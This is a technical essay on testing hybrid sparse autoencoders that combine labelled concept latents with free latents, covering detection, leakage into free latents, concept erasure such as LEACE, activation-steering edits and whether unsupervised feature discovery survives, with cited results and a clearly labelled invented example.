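Guide Labs, an AI company, has built named and unnamed concepts into a language model from the start. The company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes an embedding with three parts: about 33,000 "known" concepts that the model learns from labels, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that it learns on its own, and a residual for everything else. These correspond to a hybrid SAE's concept latents, free latents and reconstruction error.

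An SAE approximates the activations of a finished model, and training the SAE doesn't change that model. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, the decomposition is part of the model, so training can change the activations to suit the concepts. Guide Labs justifies this design by arguing that a finished model's activations can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, with no ground truth to favour one of them. Building in the decomposition settles which one the model uses, but it doesn't guarantee that the discovered concepts are the ones a person would pick out, because they have no labels.

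If most of the information behind a prediction passes through the residual, even a complete list of active concepts would explain little about why the model chose a word. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the related objection that training concept units to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B*, reports that the model has a higher average score over seven benchmarks than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, with less training computation. Those two models are older and were trained on different data, so better data for Steerling-8B could hide a drop in performance caused by the concepts. Measuring that drop would require training the same model on the same data without the concept pathways.

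## Testing whether concept latents detect and control what they name

A concept latent can match its labels and still have no effect on what the model does. Testing one therefore means checking first that the latent detects its concept, then that the free latents don't also carry the concept, and finally that changing the latent changes the model's output as intended. If an edit has no effect, the latent may detect something else, the free latents may still supply the concept, or the model may not use the concept. The first two checks test for the first two causes, so doing them first helps explain a failed edit.

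All three steps need labelled examples that the team didn't use to train the hybrid or choose its settings. Related examples also have to stay together in any data split. Yang and colleagues held out two question templates per relation and tested them on the same 1,000 people as in training, so their main test covers new phrasing but not new people. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, kept all CelebA photographs of a person on the same side of each split.

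### Detection

The team first measures each concept latent's AUC on ordinary held-out inputs, including some with several named concepts and some with none. AlignSAE's binding accuracy depends only on which concept latent is largest, so it cannot measure false alarms on text that contains none of the relations.

The team fixes each concept latent's meaning before training, but has to search the matched control for the latent that best matches each concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, which inflates detection scores. To keep the comparison fair, the team should choose the control's latent on one set of examples and score it on another.

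If the latent misses a concept in reworded text, the team can fit a new linear probe on activations from similar rewordings. If the probe succeeds, the activations encode the concept, and the latent has probably learned the original wording rather than the concept. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the concept linearly at this layer, and retraining the latent is unlikely to help.

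**Usual companions.** Suppose a companion appears in a share π₁ of the inputs with the concept and a smaller share π₀ of the others. A latent that detects only the companion has an AUC of

½ + (π₁ − π₀)/2

In the earlier ski example, snow appeared in 80% of the images with skis and 20% of those without. A pure snow detector would therefore have an AUC of 0.80 for skis. Its AUC would be 0.5 among the snowy images alone or the snowless ones alone. If a latent's AUC for skis is high overall but close to 0.5 within each of these groups, the latent is detecting snow rather than skis.

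In practice, detectors often rely on both the concept they name and things that often appear with it. He et al. studied chest X-rays in which pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) often appears together with the chest tube that treats it. They fitted a linear probe for pneumothorax to activations from RAD-DINO, an image encoder for X-rays. The probe separated untreated cases from images with neither pneumothorax nor a tube with an AUC of 0.886, and it separated treated cases from those same images with an AUC of about 0.95. Its score also predicted tubes slightly better than the true diagnosis did (AUC 0.909 versus 0.886). The probe was partly detecting tubes, and a concept latent trained on the same labels could easily do the same.

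The informative groups are often small. Only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays show a tube without pneumothorax. For their CelebA tests, He and colleagues used only pairs of attributes with at least 100 test images in each of the four combinations, a reasonable minimum for a concept and its companion.

### Unrelated information in a concept latent

A latent can detect its named concept well and still leak other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that improves its prediction of "male" by storing the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit, which can still be accurate about age.

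Research on concept bottleneck models offers several ways to measure leakage, which is information a unit contains beyond what the true concept provides. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, which is extra information about the answer, from inter-concept leakage, which is extra information about another concept. The basketball paper measures task leakage by training one linear classifier to predict the answer from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the model's predicted concepts. If the second predicts the answer better, the predicted concepts contain information about the answer that the labels don't.

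*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four designs, each trained once. Task leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. It was 0.002 for the fourth design, ECBM, but that model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A hybrid could get a similarly low score if its concept latents had no effect and all the information was in its free latents.

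Larger concept representations leave more room for leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says that concept embeddings tend to amplify it, and describes "hard" bottlenecks that round each concept to yes or no before using it. To test a hybrid for leakage, the team can hold the label fixed and check what else the latent's value predicts. If the value of "beard" predicts square jaws among bearded faces, the latent may contain information about jaws. But fuller beards could also be more common on square jaws, so the team should first group faces by a human rating of beard fullness.

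Some training methods encourage this leakage, as AlignSAE's answer-prediction loss does.

### Named concepts in the free latents

Some bottleneck models have a bypass that lets the final prediction use information from outside the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats this as a direct route for leakage. The free latents of a hybrid are a bypass of this kind, so the team needs to test them without the concept latents:

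1. Freeze the hybrid and record only the free latents, scaled to equal variance so that small ones count too.
2. Train a linear probe and several nonlinear classifiers to predict the concept from them.
3. Score the classifiers on inputs that neither they nor the hybrid trained on.
4. Repeat the procedure on the original activations, on the matched control's latents and with shuffled labels.

The original activations show how much information was available, and the control shows how much of it an SAE keeps without labels. Shuffled labels show what AUC can arise by chance. He et al. used this kind of test to set their leakage threshold at 0.523 on CelebA and 0.578 on the X-rays, where some groups were very small.

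The test is worth repeating on D_f z_free, the free half's contribution to the reconstruction, because a free latent with a tiny decoder vector may contain the concept without passing much of it to later layers.

The choice of classifier affects the result. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that it changed how stable their leakage measure was, and that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Most of their tests used synthetic data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed a concept from activations and then tried three types of classifier on them. On one dataset, a neural network was right 52.9% of the time, a support vector machine 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the more common class. Using only the neural network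 would have missed most of the remaining signal.

### Why decorrelation is not enough

AlignSAE penalises correlations between concept latents and free latents, but very small correlations can add up. Suppose 10,000 free latents are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.01 with the concept. The share of the concept's variance that a linear probe can explain is the sum of the squared correlations:

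10,000 × 0.01² = 1

The probe predicts the concept perfectly, although no single latent explains more than 0.01% of the concept's variance. Even if the latents' correlations with the concept were only 0.005, the probe could explain 25% of that variance.

A team that looks only at the largest correlations would find nothing unusual. The summed penalty includes this leakage, but noise can hide it. Yang and colleagues trained with batches of 64, in which unrelated latents have chance correlations of about 0.13. Across 10,000 latents, the largest chance correlation in a batch would be close to 0.5, and the squares sum to about 159. The leakage raises the expected total to about 160, but the total varies by about 2 from batch to batch by chance alone.

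Larger batches would reduce the noise, but a low penalty still wouldn't guarantee low leakage, because free latents can be correlated with each other. Suppose one free latent equals c + 10n and another equals 10n, where c is the concept, n is unrelated to it, and both have variance 1. (Adding a constant to each latent would keep them positive.) Their correlations with the concept are about 0.1 and 0, so the penalty is only 0.01. But subtracting the second latent from the first gives c exactly.

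Linear probes would detect both of these cases, but they can't detect an exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two properties is present. Suppose half of the texts are in French and half are formal, independently of each other. One free latent detects formal text, and another detects texts that are French or formal but not both.

| Text | "Formal" latent | "Exactly one" latent |
|---|---|---|
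| French and formal | 1 | 0 |
| French and informal | 0 | 1 |
| Not French, formal | 1 | 1 |
| Not French, informal | 0 | 0 |

Each latent averages 0.5 on both French and non-French texts, so neither correlates with French. A linear probe trained on both latents gives every text the same score. But a text is French exactly when the two latents differ, which a small neural network can easily learn.

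A single ReLU latent can't compute an exclusive-or from two linear directions, so this exact case occurs only if the activation already contains the combination. Less extreme nonlinear leakage seems common, and the best evidence for it comes from research on concept erasure.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method, least-squares concept erasure, for removing a labelled concept from activations. It proves that three conditions are equivalent:

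- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the concept.
- The average activation is the same with and without the concept.
- No linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess, under any convex loss (a class that includes the usual loss for logistic regression).

For a yes/no concept, let δ be the difference between the average activations with and without it, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix. The formula then simplifies to

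h′ = h − a(h)δ, where a(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

a(h) measures how much of the concept the activation contains, as a linear probe would, and δ is the direction along which the edit removes it. They correspond to a concept latent's value and decoder vector. Among edits of this linear form that remove the covariance, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

LEACE exactly achieves the decorrelation that a penalty aims for, at least on the data used to fit it. He et al. applied it to four image encoders and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, then tried to recover the erased attribute.

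| Classifier | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the fitting data | 0.500 |
| Linear, new faces | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, new faces | 0.863–0.903 |

The first result holds by construction and provides no evidence about new data. The last result shows that most of the information survived in nonlinear form. These results come from ordinary activations, and a hybrid's free latents might contain less of this information. But even a perfect decorrelation penalty would not by itself remove this kind of leakage.

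Stronger erasers exist. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that the fewer dimensions its method kept, the harder a concept was to recover, but keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. A probe's failure to recover a concept therefore rules out leakage only to similar classifiers.

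### Leakage when concepts occur together

A free latent for square jaws is a legitimate discovery, and it should help to predict beards if the two usually occur together. The team therefore needs to know whether the free latents contain more information about beards than jaw shape provides. It can test this by predicting beards separately among faces with similar jaws.

Removing the overall correlation can make this worse. In the earlier example, where beard (c) and square jaw (s) had a correlation of 0.6, training the concept half first left the free half with s − 0.6c. This value is uncorrelated with beards overall, but among faces with the same jaw, it depends only on the beard and so identifies it perfectly.

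He and colleagues prove that something like this is unavoidable for correlated yes/no properties. If activations contain no linear information about beards overall but still linearly separate square jaws from other jaws, they must contain linear information about beards within at least one of the two jaw groups. So the free half can't have both zero correlation with beards and a clean latent for square jaws. The proof directly supports the worry that separating the halves can damage discovery.

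An overall test can miss information that remains after a concept is erased, as it did with the X-rays. After LEACE erased the chest-tube concept from the activations, the best classifier detected tubes with an AUC of 0.804. The diagnosis alone predicts tubes with an AUC of 0.886, so the activations appeared to contain no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. But among X-rays with the same diagnosis, a classifier still detected tubes with an AUC of 0.771.

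He and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts the tube's average effect from each image that has a tube. After the subtraction, a neural network's AUC within diagnosis groups was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the untouched activations. In *Concept-SAE*, the free half receives a similar remainder, so training the concept half first might increase this form of leakage.

It is better to remove information about the concept within each group. A version of LEACE that does this left about as much tube information within groups (0.767) as ordinary LEACE, but it reduced the linear pneumothorax probe's AUC much less, from 0.907 to 0.865 rather than to 0.731. A hybrid could also compute its decorrelation penalty within groups, provided the team has labels for the companion.

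### Three ways to edit an activation

Once the team knows what the latent detects and how much of the concept is represented outside it, the team can test whether the latent controls the concept. Let z be the concept latent's value and d its decoder vector.

**Adding the decoder vector** d changes the activation h to h + αd, where α is the strength. The rest of the activation stays the same, including anything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

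**Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction** means changing z to z′, decoding the whole code and passing the result to the next layer. This also discards the reconstruction error, so the team should either run the unedited reconstruction as a control or add the error back, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does. With the error added back, the new activation is

h + (z′ − z)d

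so the edit is the same as adding the decoder vector with a strength that depends on the input.

**Zeroing the latent** sets z′ to 0. If the team keeps the reconstruction error, this subtracts zd, which removes only the latent's own contribution.

Suppose an activation has 5 units along a concept's direction, and the concept latent's decoder vector has length one and points in that direction. The concept latent contributes 3 units, free latents contribute 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 is reconstruction error.

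| Edit | Units left |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Unedited reconstruction | 4.5 |
| Zero the latent, keep the error | 2 |
| Zero the latent, discard the error | 1.5 |
| Add the decoder vector at strength −5 | 0 |

If later layers can detect the concept from only 1 unit, zeroing the latent won't change the output, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. A strength of −5 removes the concept from this input but would leave −3 on an input that started with 2 units, so no fixed strength works for every input.

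It isn't always clear which edit a published test used. In their main text, Yang and colleagues add the new relation's decoder vector to the activation. One part of their appendix instead describes setting the original relation's latent to zero and the new one to α, then replacing the activation with the decoded result. A strength of 2 means an increase of 2 in the first version and a final value of 2 in the second, which is a decrease if the latent was already higher.

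In a language model, the team also has to decide which tokens to edit. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the estimated effect of zeroing single latents with the effect implied by a probe that read only the final token. When the two effects had the same sign, the probe typically overstated the effect by a factor of 7.5 to 11. It also missed latents that affected the output through earlier tokens, so probe weights can't replace an actual edit.

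### Choosing the strength

The latent's usual values can guide which strengths to test. If a gender latent usually lies between 4 and 8 when the concept is present, the team could set it to 0, 4, 6 and 8, then try 16 to see whether the output breaks down. The team should choose the strength on one set of inputs and report the result on another. AlignSAE's swaps worked best at a moderate strength and mostly failed at a high one, so results across all tested strengths are more informative than the best result alone.

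If steering a latent has an effect only at values far outside its normal range, the vector can push the output, but this is little evidence of how the model uses the concept. Kulkarni and colleagues steered every latent with the same high value, regardless of its usual range. They also did not edit real images, which have other properties that steering could damage. Their steering scores therefore show whether a latent can produce a concept, but not whether it can change one property of an image without changing the others.

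The team should compare methods at the same level of side effects, for example by setting each method to the largest strength that changes no more than, say, 5% of unrelated answers. Comparing success rates alone would favor a vector that succeeds on 85% of inputs but changes 40% of unrelated answers over one that succeeds on 80% and changes 5%, though most users would prefer the latter.

### Measuring side effects

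The team needs labels for properties that the edit should leave unchanged, especially those that often occur with the concept. *MANCE* (2026) trains a new classifier to check whether the erased concept can still be detected and uses a separate one to measure damage to other attributes. For a hybrid, the team should also check the model's output, since changing the activation may not change the output.

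An edit's intended effect and its side effects need separate scores. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* reports "cause", which measures whether an edit changes the intended attribute, and "isolation", which measures whether other attributes stay the same. In one test an SAE scored 0.71 on cause and 0.46 on isolation, and in another it scored 0.39 and 0.81. The averages, 0.58 and 0.60, are nearly equal even though the first edit was more effective and less precise than the second.

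Almost any large edit makes a model worse, so the team should also try random vectors of the same length. *LEACE* used a similar control when it removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, a cruder erasure method, raised it to 3.24. The random control shows that part-of-speech information affects the model's predictions, but testing with SAL alone would have greatly exaggerated the effect.

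A final check is to zero the latent on inputs that don't contain the concept. The output should barely change. If it changes more than that, the latent is contributing something other than the concept on those inputs.

### Comparing the latent with simpler directions

The team should compare the concept latent with a linear probe's direction and with the difference between average activations on examples with and without the concept. All three methods should use the same labels, layer and tokens, with the strength chosen separately for each. The team should balance the examples by companion before computing the averages.

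Yang and colleagues compared AlignSAE's swaps on two-step questions with those of an ordinary SAE and a probe direction, but not with those of a difference-in-means direction, which steered better than a probe on AxBench. LEACE is a strong baseline for removing a concept because it removes all the information about the concept that a linear probe could read, not just the part carried by the concept latent.

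These comparisons also help to identify the cause of a failure.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Zeroing the latent changes little, but LEACE changes the output | Free latents or the reconstruction error still supply the concept |
| Neither zeroing nor LEACE changes the output | The model doesn't use linear information about the concept here, or gets it from other tokens or layers |
| The unedited reconstruction has the same effect as the edit | The reconstruction error matters, not the concept |
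| A random vector of the same length has the same effect | The edit disrupts the model in general |
| The concept changes, and so does its companion | The decoder vector includes the companion |
| The difference between averages works as well, with no more side effects | The latent works, but control doesn't require a hybrid |

The version of AlignSAE without a decorrelation loss, which detected relations but could hardly swap them, may belong in the first row. Yang and colleagues attribute the failed swaps to leakage but don't report probing the free latents. Running the same linear and nonlinear probes on the free latents of AlignSAE with and without that loss would test their explanation.

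## Testing whether feature discovery survives

A team needs labels to test a concept latent, and features that nobody has named have no labels. The team can still test the claim that the hybrid's free latents find unspecified features about as well as a matched SAE trained without labels. Before training, it should decide how large a shortfall would refute the claim, for example recovering 10 percentage points fewer of the features it checks.

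A few good examples can't show whether feature discovery survives. The four free latents shown for *Concept-SAE* could come from a hybrid that lost no features or from one that lost most of them.

Feature discovery has to be measured against another SAE because no complete list of a model's features exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of eight widths on one layer of GPT-2 small. Larger SAEs added features that smaller ones lacked, but they also merged features. For example, six latents can represent three colours and three shapes separately, while nine can represent every combination, such as "blue square", with one active latent instead of two.

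To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in those vectors. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Neither the single latent nor the set of parts is the only correct description, so a test shouldn't penalise a hybrid just for having one where the control has the other.

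### Reconstruction and the model's own loss

The easiest comparison uses the squared reconstruction error and the language model's own prediction loss. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, score the second as

(H\* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's loss with the original activation, H\* its loss with the reconstruction and H₀ its loss with zeros in place of the activation. If H is 3 and H₀ is 10, a score of 0.98 means that the reconstruction raises the loss to 3.14.

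Both measures depend heavily on how many latents are active. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each kind that average between 20 and 200 active latents, and comparing the curves. For a hybrid, the count has to include active concept latents.

A clearly worse curve suggests that the labels have damaged the code, but an equal one shows little about discovery. Leask and colleagues' SAEs illustrate how much can change without affecting the score:

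| Latents | Average active | Squared error | Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

Halving the largest dictionary lowers the loss score by only 0.002, so a hybrid could lose thousands of features without noticeably changing that score. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. Among the more than 200 SAEs in *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption.

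Total error can also hide a loss in the free half if the concept half reconstructs its own concepts better than the control does. The team should therefore measure the error separately on inputs that contain none of the named concepts.

### Matching latents across training runs

Next, the team can check how many of the control's latents also appear in the hybrid. It shouldn't expect all of them, because even SAEs trained without labels differ from each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

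They paired the latents of two SAEs twice, once by decoder vectors and once by encoder rows, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

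A hybrid that shares 40% of its control's latents may therefore have lost nothing. The team needs at least two controls, trained with the same settings but different seeds, to find out how much overlap is normal. It should first remove the control latents that detect named concepts, since the hybrid's free half isn't supposed to contain those.

The hybrid also needs a different random seed from the SAEs it is compared with. Paulo and Belrose learned that all SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, which probably inflated the overlap another group found between layers. If the hybrid instead starts from a trained SAE, the right control is that same SAE finetuned on the same data without labels. If the latents are frozen, as in Kulkarni and colleagues' method, overlap mainly measures how many latents pruning removed.

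**Low overlap doesn't prove that the hybrid's features are worse.** Many unshared latents have a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, latents found with more seeds were easier to describe, so a hybrid is more worrying if it lacks latents found in every control than if it lacks latents found in only one.

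**High overlap doesn't prove that the features are intact.** In the earlier example of beards and square jaws, the free latent had the correct decoder vector, v, but its value was s − 0.6c, so it depended on beards as well as jaws. Its decoder vector would match that of the control's "square jaw" latent perfectly, and its encoder row, v − 0.6u, would have a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the correct one. The latent would therefore pass both parts of the test, even though its values would correlate with the control latent's at only 0.8. The team should also compare the values of matched latents, again using two controls as the baseline.

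Leask and colleagues provide a method, called stitching, for investigating the unmatched latents. They added latents one at a time from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to lower its error. More similar ones tended to raise it, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice.

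The larger SAE had 657 latents below the threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure". On inputs where that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. A team could add unmatched control latents to its hybrid and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the hybrid probably lacked the information in those latents, but if it rises, other latents in the hybrid probably already represent it.

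### Concepts spread over several latents

Matching assumes that each concept has one latent, which is often false for concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for days, years, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B appear to lie on smooth curves and surfaces. They call these shapes manifolds but leave open whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

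The researchers then trained five types of SAE on the same layer. All five spread each concept over many heavily overlapping latents, each covering part of the curve, rather than giving it a small, fixed group. When the concept was the year, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, while others tracked the decade. An SAE like this may represent 1987 well without having a latent for "1987" or for "year".

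The same problem affects concept latents. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle. A single concept latent for the day can only add multiples of one decoder vector. These multiples lie on a line, which can explain at most half of the circle's variance, so the free latents have to represent the rest. A leakage test would then find the day in the free latents, however accurate the labels were. Because latents can't be negative, the team would need to reserve at least three for this concept, with decoder vectors pointing in different directions around the circle.

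Matching can also fail when two SAEs represent the circle equally well. Suppose the control has decoder vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the hybrid has them at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct any point on the circle with at most two active latents. But the closest vectors between the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the measured overlap is zero. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equivalent solutions like these may explain some of the differences between seeds.

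Stitching would help here, because adding a control latent to a hybrid that already reconstructs the circle would raise the error. The team could also compare whole groups of latents, but similarity between decoder vectors is a poor guide to which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with three latents each for colours, days and temperature. They recovered the groups by measuring which latents fire together, but not by using cosine similarity between decoder vectors.

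### Withholding labelled concepts

A more direct test is to label some concepts but leave them out of the hybrid's training. With 140 labelled concepts, a team could train concept latents for 100 and then search the free latents for the other 40. It would run the same search on the controls. The 40 should include some concepts that often occur with a named concept and some that don't, because the distortions described earlier mainly affect the first kind.

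Board games are useful for developing this test because a program can compute the correct labels from the moves. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained over 500 SAEs on a chess model and over 500 on an Othello model. Both models had learned only from lists of moves, yet linear probes could recover the board state from their activations.

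For chess, the researchers checked 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. To calculate coverage, they found the latent and threshold with the highest F1 score for each property, then averaged those scores. The reconstruction score measures how well the latents together recover the whole board, using only latents with at least 95% precision for a particular piece on a particular square.

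| Method | Coverage, chess | Coverage, Othello | Board reconstruction, chess | Board reconstruction, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The best unsupervised SAEs covered the chess properties only about half as well as probes did. A hybrid that recovers half of its withheld concepts might therefore be doing as well as its control. Searching through thousands of latents can also produce a fairly high score by itself, as the Othello result for an untrained model shows, so the team needs a similar untrained-model baseline.

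The board reconstruction scores are much higher than the coverage scores because several latents can together identify a piece that no single latent detects reliably. A withheld-concept test should therefore score small groups of latents as well as single ones. *SAEBench* does this by training classifiers on the best one, two or five latents.

SAEs with 8,192 latents covered more properties than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes had similar scores on the usual measures, sparsity and loss. Researchers could test a hybrid in the same setting by training concept latents for half of the 768 chess properties and searching the free latents for the other half.

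The withheld concepts are ones that people thought of and could label. If the free latents recover them, they probably recover similar unnamed concepts too, but this is weaker evidence that they can find features nobody expected.

### Dead, absorbed and interpretable latents

Some checks on free latents don't require a list of the features they should find. The simplest is to count dead latents. A latent that fires once in 20 million tokens will often look dead in a sample of 10 million, so the team should test the hybrid and the controls on the same large sample. Some TopK SAEs have an extra loss that helps revive dead latents, and if the control has it, the hybrid needs it too.

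*SAEBench* tests for absorption by finding words whose first letter a linear probe detects but the main latents for that letter miss or respond to only weakly. Few teams would reserve concept latents for first letters, so this test mostly measures the latents not reserved for named concepts.

Chanin and colleagues confirm that lower absorption scores are better in this benchmark, which makes damage the likelier explanation for the G-SAE's higher scores.

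*SAEBench* can also test whether the free latents keep unnamed concepts separate. One test trains a classifier to recognise professions from examples in which profession and gender always go together, then zeroes a few latents related to gender. If those latents represent gender separately from profession, the classifier should get better at recognising professions. A related test zeroes the latents for one category and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. Chanin and colleagues found that the two tests could favour different SAEs, and couldn't fully explain why, so a team should use both.

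A language model measures the interpretability of each latent by writing a description of it from examples that activate it, then using the description to predict which other texts will activate it. On one pair of SAEs, Paulo and Belrose got an average score of 0.72, with the middle half of the scores between 0.62 and 0.80. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, measuring the difference between two SAEs' average scores to within 0.02 takes about 340 latents from each. Karvonen and colleagues note that scores like these often fail to distinguish between types of SAE, so equal averages are weak evidence that nothing changed.

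The team should report counts of latents as well as rates. Suppose a control has 10,000 latents, of which 5% are dead and 70% of the rest are interpretable. A hybrid has 9,900 free latents, of which 12% are dead and 72% of the rest are interpretable. The hybrid has the higher interpretability rate but only 6,273 interpretable latents, compared with 6,650 in the control. These counts still don't measure the number of distinct discoveries, because feature splitting also adds interpretable latents.

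### Competition for width and active latents

If the free latents do worse than the control, the labels may have distorted them or the concept latents may have taken up too much space, and these problems need different fixes.

Reserving latents does more harm in a small SAE. In Leask and colleagues' results, halving the width from 1,536 to 768 raised the squared error by 23%, while halving it from 98,304 to 49,152 raised it by only 6%. A narrower free half is also more prone to feature hedging, the mixing of correlated features that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow SAEs. Widening the SAE reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption, so the team should measure both after changing the width.

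Feature discovery can lose fewer latents than the number reserved for named concepts. An unsupervised control SAE would use some of its latents for those concepts anyway, so 500 reserved latents may replace several hundred that the control uses for the same purpose.

When the top-k rule covers the whole code, active concept latents also displace the weakest free latents, so features that usually have small values are affected most. The label loss can make this worse by pushing concept latents to large values. AlignSAE's binding loss doesn't require concept latents to be inactive when their concepts are absent, so all six concept latents could take up six of the k places on every input.

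Giving concept latents a separate budget, as Kulkarni and colleagues do, prevents this. But a hybrid with 32 places for free latents and 5 for concept latents can have 37 active at once, so its control should have k = 37. Otherwise, the hybrid will have an unfair advantage in reconstruction.

A second, smaller control can show whether the free latents do worse because they have less space or because the labels distort them. Suppose a hybrid has 9,500 free latents and 500 concept latents, and on average 27 of its 32 active latents are free. The main control has 10,000 latents and k = 32, and the smaller one has 9,500 and k = 27. The smaller control also has to represent the named concepts, so the free latents should do at least as well as it does if the labels are harmless. If the free latents do worse than the main control but about as well as the smaller one, lack of space is the likely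 cause, and the team could widen the SAE or raise k. If they also do worse than the smaller control, the labels have probably distorted them.

### An invented example

Suppose a team trains a hybrid with 10,000 latents, 100 of them for named concepts, and withholds another 40 labelled concepts. It also trains two controls. Before training, it decides that "about as well" means the hybrid's recovery rate for the withheld concepts is at most 10 percentage points lower. These numbers are invented.

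| Measure | Control 1 | Control 2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with control 1 | – | 60% | 45% |
| Withheld concepts recovered | 30 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

In the hybrid, 55% of the control's features have no match, but 40% differ even between the two controls, so the relevant difference is 15 percentage points, or about 1,500 latents. One unusual run could produce a gap this large, so the team should repeat the comparison with more seeds. If the gap remains, adding the labels changed the SAE's learned features more than a new seed does. Only 1% of the latents are reserved, so lack of width is unlikely to be the reason, but competition for active places could be.

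The 1,500 latents could be lost discoveries, or the hybrid could represent the same information in a different way, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the hybrid's features are worse. The team can add the latents to the hybrid to see whether its error falls, and check whether people can describe them.

The withheld concepts test feature discovery more directly, but 40 are too few to settle whether it survives. Suppose control 1 and the hybrid both recovered 25 of them, only the control recovered another 5, only the hybrid recovered 2 more, and neither recovered the remaining 8. The hybrid's shortfall would be 3 concepts, or 7.5 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 20, so the team couldn't tell whether the hybrid stays within its 10-point limit.

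If the two SAEs' results kept differing on the same share of concepts, withholding about 260 concepts would narrow the interval to 5 points on either side. The team could also get more evidence from the labels it already has by training more hybrids, each withholding a different 40 of the 140 concepts.

The team should also look at which concepts the hybrid missed. If all five that only the control recovered often occur with a named concept, it becomes more likely that distortion by the labels caused the misses, although five cases are too few to be sure. For now, the team can report that the hybrid and control learned noticeably different features, and that the hybrid may have lost anywhere from none to a fifth of the withheld concepts.
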